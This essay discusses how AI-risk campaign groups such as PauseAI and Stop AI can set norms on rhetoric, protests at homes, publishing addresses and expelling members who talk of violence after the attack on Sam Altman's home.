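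These are good rules, and stricter than the law. Their main weakness is that they cover only PauseAI's own spaces, so it isn't clear what happens to a member who abuses an AI researcher from a personal account. Lozano and Oyekanmi report that Discord banned the man accused of attacking Altman's home, citing "off-platform behavior". A campaign group could likewise say it will expel people for threats they make elsewhere.

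PauseAI also lets anyone join its Discord server, because it wants to work in the open. It can't vet everyone who joins, so its moderators have to spot trouble after people arrive.

Stop AI promises nonviolence too, but its protests have involved more conflict with the law. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter went to jail over an order barring him from OpenAI's premises. Defying such an order would break PauseAI's pledge to obey the law, but it isn't violence. People in many movements have openly broken laws and accepted the punishment, and a reader can think Reichstadter was wrong without equating him with someone who throws a firebomb.

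### Mowshowitz's two lists

After the attack on Altman's home, Zvi Mowshowitz listed things that campaigners should stop saying even if they believe them. The list begins with "murderer" and "evil", and he considers "mass murderer" and "child murderer" especially bad. He would also drop "what did you expect" and the claims that AI companies brought violence on themselves and that violence is the inevitable result of nobody stopping them. He makes an exception for people who are legally murderers.

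His second list is of things people may say if they believe them. They can state a p(doom), or say "if X happens, Y will follow" when they think Y is very likely (his example is more than 90%). They can call creating minds more powerful than ours an existential threat, and Anthropic's Mythos a weapon of mass destruction. He says he could be persuaded that he is wrong about particular phrases.

The claims on the acceptable list have to be honest, which Soares also asks for. The other list covers language to drop even when the speaker sincerely believes it, because Mowshowitz thinks it angers people and adds to the danger without telling anyone much.

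A speaker who believes that an executive is a mass murderer may feel that this rule forces her to lie. If she thinks his work has a 95% chance of killing everyone, she could say, "He is taking a risk with all our lives that nobody has the right to take, and I think it's one of the worst things anyone has ever done." That tells listeners her forecast and how strongly she condemns him. Calling him a murderer would also imply either that he has already killed somebody, which is false, or that he means to, which her forecast doesn't show, since he may sincerely believe that he is making the world safer. American law treats some extremely reckless killings as murder, but only after someone has died.

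So she can usually give up the word "murderer" without hiding what she believes. She does lose some force, since the word is short and memorable and her replacement takes nearly thirty words. Mowshowitz cites the writer Andy Masley, who compares the problem to how people talk about abortion. Many opponents of abortion sincerely consider it murder, but after gunmen had killed several abortion providers, even they had good reason to choose their words about individual doctors carefully.

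Mowshowitz's distinction is harder to apply to the phrase "weapon of mass destruction". It describes a product rather than a person, but anyone who accepts the description will conclude that the product's makers are building weapons of a kind governments have gone to war over. Someone worried about inflaming listeners could instead describe what Mythos can do.

He also asks people to stop being venomous towards those they disagree with and accusing them of bad faith. He sometimes tells people that they don't believe what they are saying, but thinks this requires very strong evidence. That standard applies both to critics who call worried people frauds and to campaigners who assume that every optimist is protecting a salary.

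### Offices, homes and addresses

Protesters outside a company's office are addressing an organisation at its workplace. Employees can read the placards, argue or walk past. A hunger strike there is more coercive, because passers-by and executives may feel responsible for whether the striker lives, but it threatens nobody else. A group that supports a hunger strike should make sure the striker has medical care and can stop without shame.

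Some tactics aimed at one person are lawful but uncomfortable. Goldman also reports that someone served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage. A subpoena is an ordinary legal demand for evidence, and a public figure can put up with receiving one in front of an audience. But a stranger approaching an executive will seem more frightening after an attack, so campaigners should immediately make clear who they are and what they want.

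Protests at homes are much harder to defend. Families and neighbours didn't choose to build AI, and after the firebombing people inside can't tell whether a stranger at the gate is peaceful or dangerous. Campaigners can protest at the office instead, so they would lose very little by ruling out homes. PauseAI's pledge for protesters doesn't mention homes, and the group would do well to add a rule against protesting there.

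The most careless publication of an address was by a newspaper, the San Francisco Standard. After an apparent second attack on Altman's home, it printed the address with a photograph of the outside of the house, which Mowshowitz noted in disbelief. He admits that a determined person could have found the address anyway. But the story showed it to people who would never have looked it up, while some of them were cheering the first attack.

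The EA Forum has a better test for personal information. Its moderators ask how sensitive the information is, how relevant it is to an important discussion, and how public it already is. An executive's political donations could pass this test, but his home address would fail because readers don't need it to judge what his company does.

Junior employees deserve more protection than executives. Others may criticise an engineer's choice to work at an AI company, and it is fair to publish an open letter asking her to resign or to hand her a leaflet outside the office. But she hasn't chosen a public role and probably has no security guards. Two existing rules would help. PauseAI tells people to stop when asked, and the EA Forum considers it spam to send direct messages about the same subject to more than ten strangers, and asks the sender to write a public post instead. A campaigner who wants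 to reach 300 engineers could follow both rules by publishing one letter instead of messaging them individually.

### When a member talks of violence

In November 2025 Stop AI had to decide what to do about Sam Kirchner, one of its co-founders. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group alleged that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and had said things that renounced nonviolence. The statement also said the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

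Stop AI withheld the money, told the police about the possible danger to AI developers and expelled him. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, citing the same statement, adds that members met him later on the day of the alleged assault and that he accepted responsibility. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and advised staff not to wear clothes with its logo.

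The group did the most important things right. It warned the people who might be in danger, through the police, and didn't keep quiet to protect its reputation. It was less frank in its statement, which called Kirchner "one of our members" without mentioning that he had helped found the group.

Expulsion protects a group's reputation better than it protects the public, because expelled people may lose the friends who were watching them. Stop AI's call to the police therefore mattered more than its decision to expel the member. It would also have made sense for someone he trusted to stay in touch with him, if it was safe.

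Expelling someone doesn't fully protect the group's name either. Stop AI told Goldman that it had removed two co-founders in 2025 and that its leaders were committed to nonviolence. One appears to have been Reichstadter. In April 2026 Mowshowitz still called him "StopAI's Guido Reichstadter" when criticising his statement about the attack on Altman's home.

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, the host of a podcast about extinction risk, as its director of public engagement. He had earlier said that the "proper reaction" to the risks was to burn down AI labs, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. When this came out, the Center quickly announced that it was "parting ways" with him. It is unclear from the phrase "proper reaction" whether he was urging people to commit arson or describing how angry he thought they ought to be.

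The difference matters a great deal for judging him, but less for deciding whether he could speak for the Center. A spokesman speaks in his organisation's name, and most of the public will hear only the worst thing he has said. The Center could reasonably let him go without considering him dangerous. A forum shouldn't expel an ordinary member on the same grounds, since nobody thinks he speaks for the forum. A moderator can ask what he meant and give him a chance to withdraw the statement.

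Groups also have to decide what to say when someone on their fringes is accused of an attack. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack along with "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and then described the suspect's contact with its server. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had no reported connection with the suspect, condemned the attack on the day it happened. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) also called on the police and courts to hold those responsible to account.

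The facts in such a statement are more useful than the condemnation, because outsiders can check them. Critics can always say that a condemnation came too late or used the wrong words, and Mowshowitz complains that people demand impossible standards from organisations that did nothing wrong. He doesn't hold PauseAI responsible for everyone who posts on a public server, but he thinks any group whose slogans are repeated by a violent person should examine its messages closely.

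### Watching for attackers without treating critics as suspects

AI companies have good reason to look for threats against their staff, and so do the forums where people worried about AI meet. But almost everyone who criticises AI companies harshly is harmless, which makes the few dangerous people hard to identify. Suppose 100,000 people post angry criticism of AI executives, and ten of them would attack someone. A screening system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the others will flag about 1,009 people. About 1,000 of them are harmless, so a flagged person has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

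That could justify having a trained person reread the flagged posts, but not calling the police about all 1,009 people, keeping their names for years or telling their employers. A system would do better if it looked for signs of an attack, such as threats, home addresses or attempts to buy weapons, and ignored opinions about extinction, because a high p(doom) is far too common to identify the few people who are dangerous. Someone who learns that a company has put her on a list for attending a lawful protest may also stop attending, and will have less reason to report a fellow protester who frightens her.

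The LessWrong user who objected to Habryka's approach suggested working with the police to set up fake online communities that would catch people looking for accomplices. That might stop an attack, but the fake communities would have to be separate from real forums. If members of PauseAI's server suspected that half the accounts belonged to investigators, the frightened newcomers who most need to talk to someone would stay away.

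Some people go further and treat the forecast itself as the offence. Mowshowitz reports that a White House official equated talking about the logical consequences of superintelligence with incitement to violence. At least one other person called for an end to "non-expert activism" after the attack. A government that acted on these views would punish people for saying what several heads of AI companies have said.

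The same rules should apply to people who want AI development to go faster, a few of whom have also made threats. A forum that removes an AI executive's address should also remove Yudkowsky's, and a company that bars someone for threatening its engineers should also discipline an engineer who threatens a protester.
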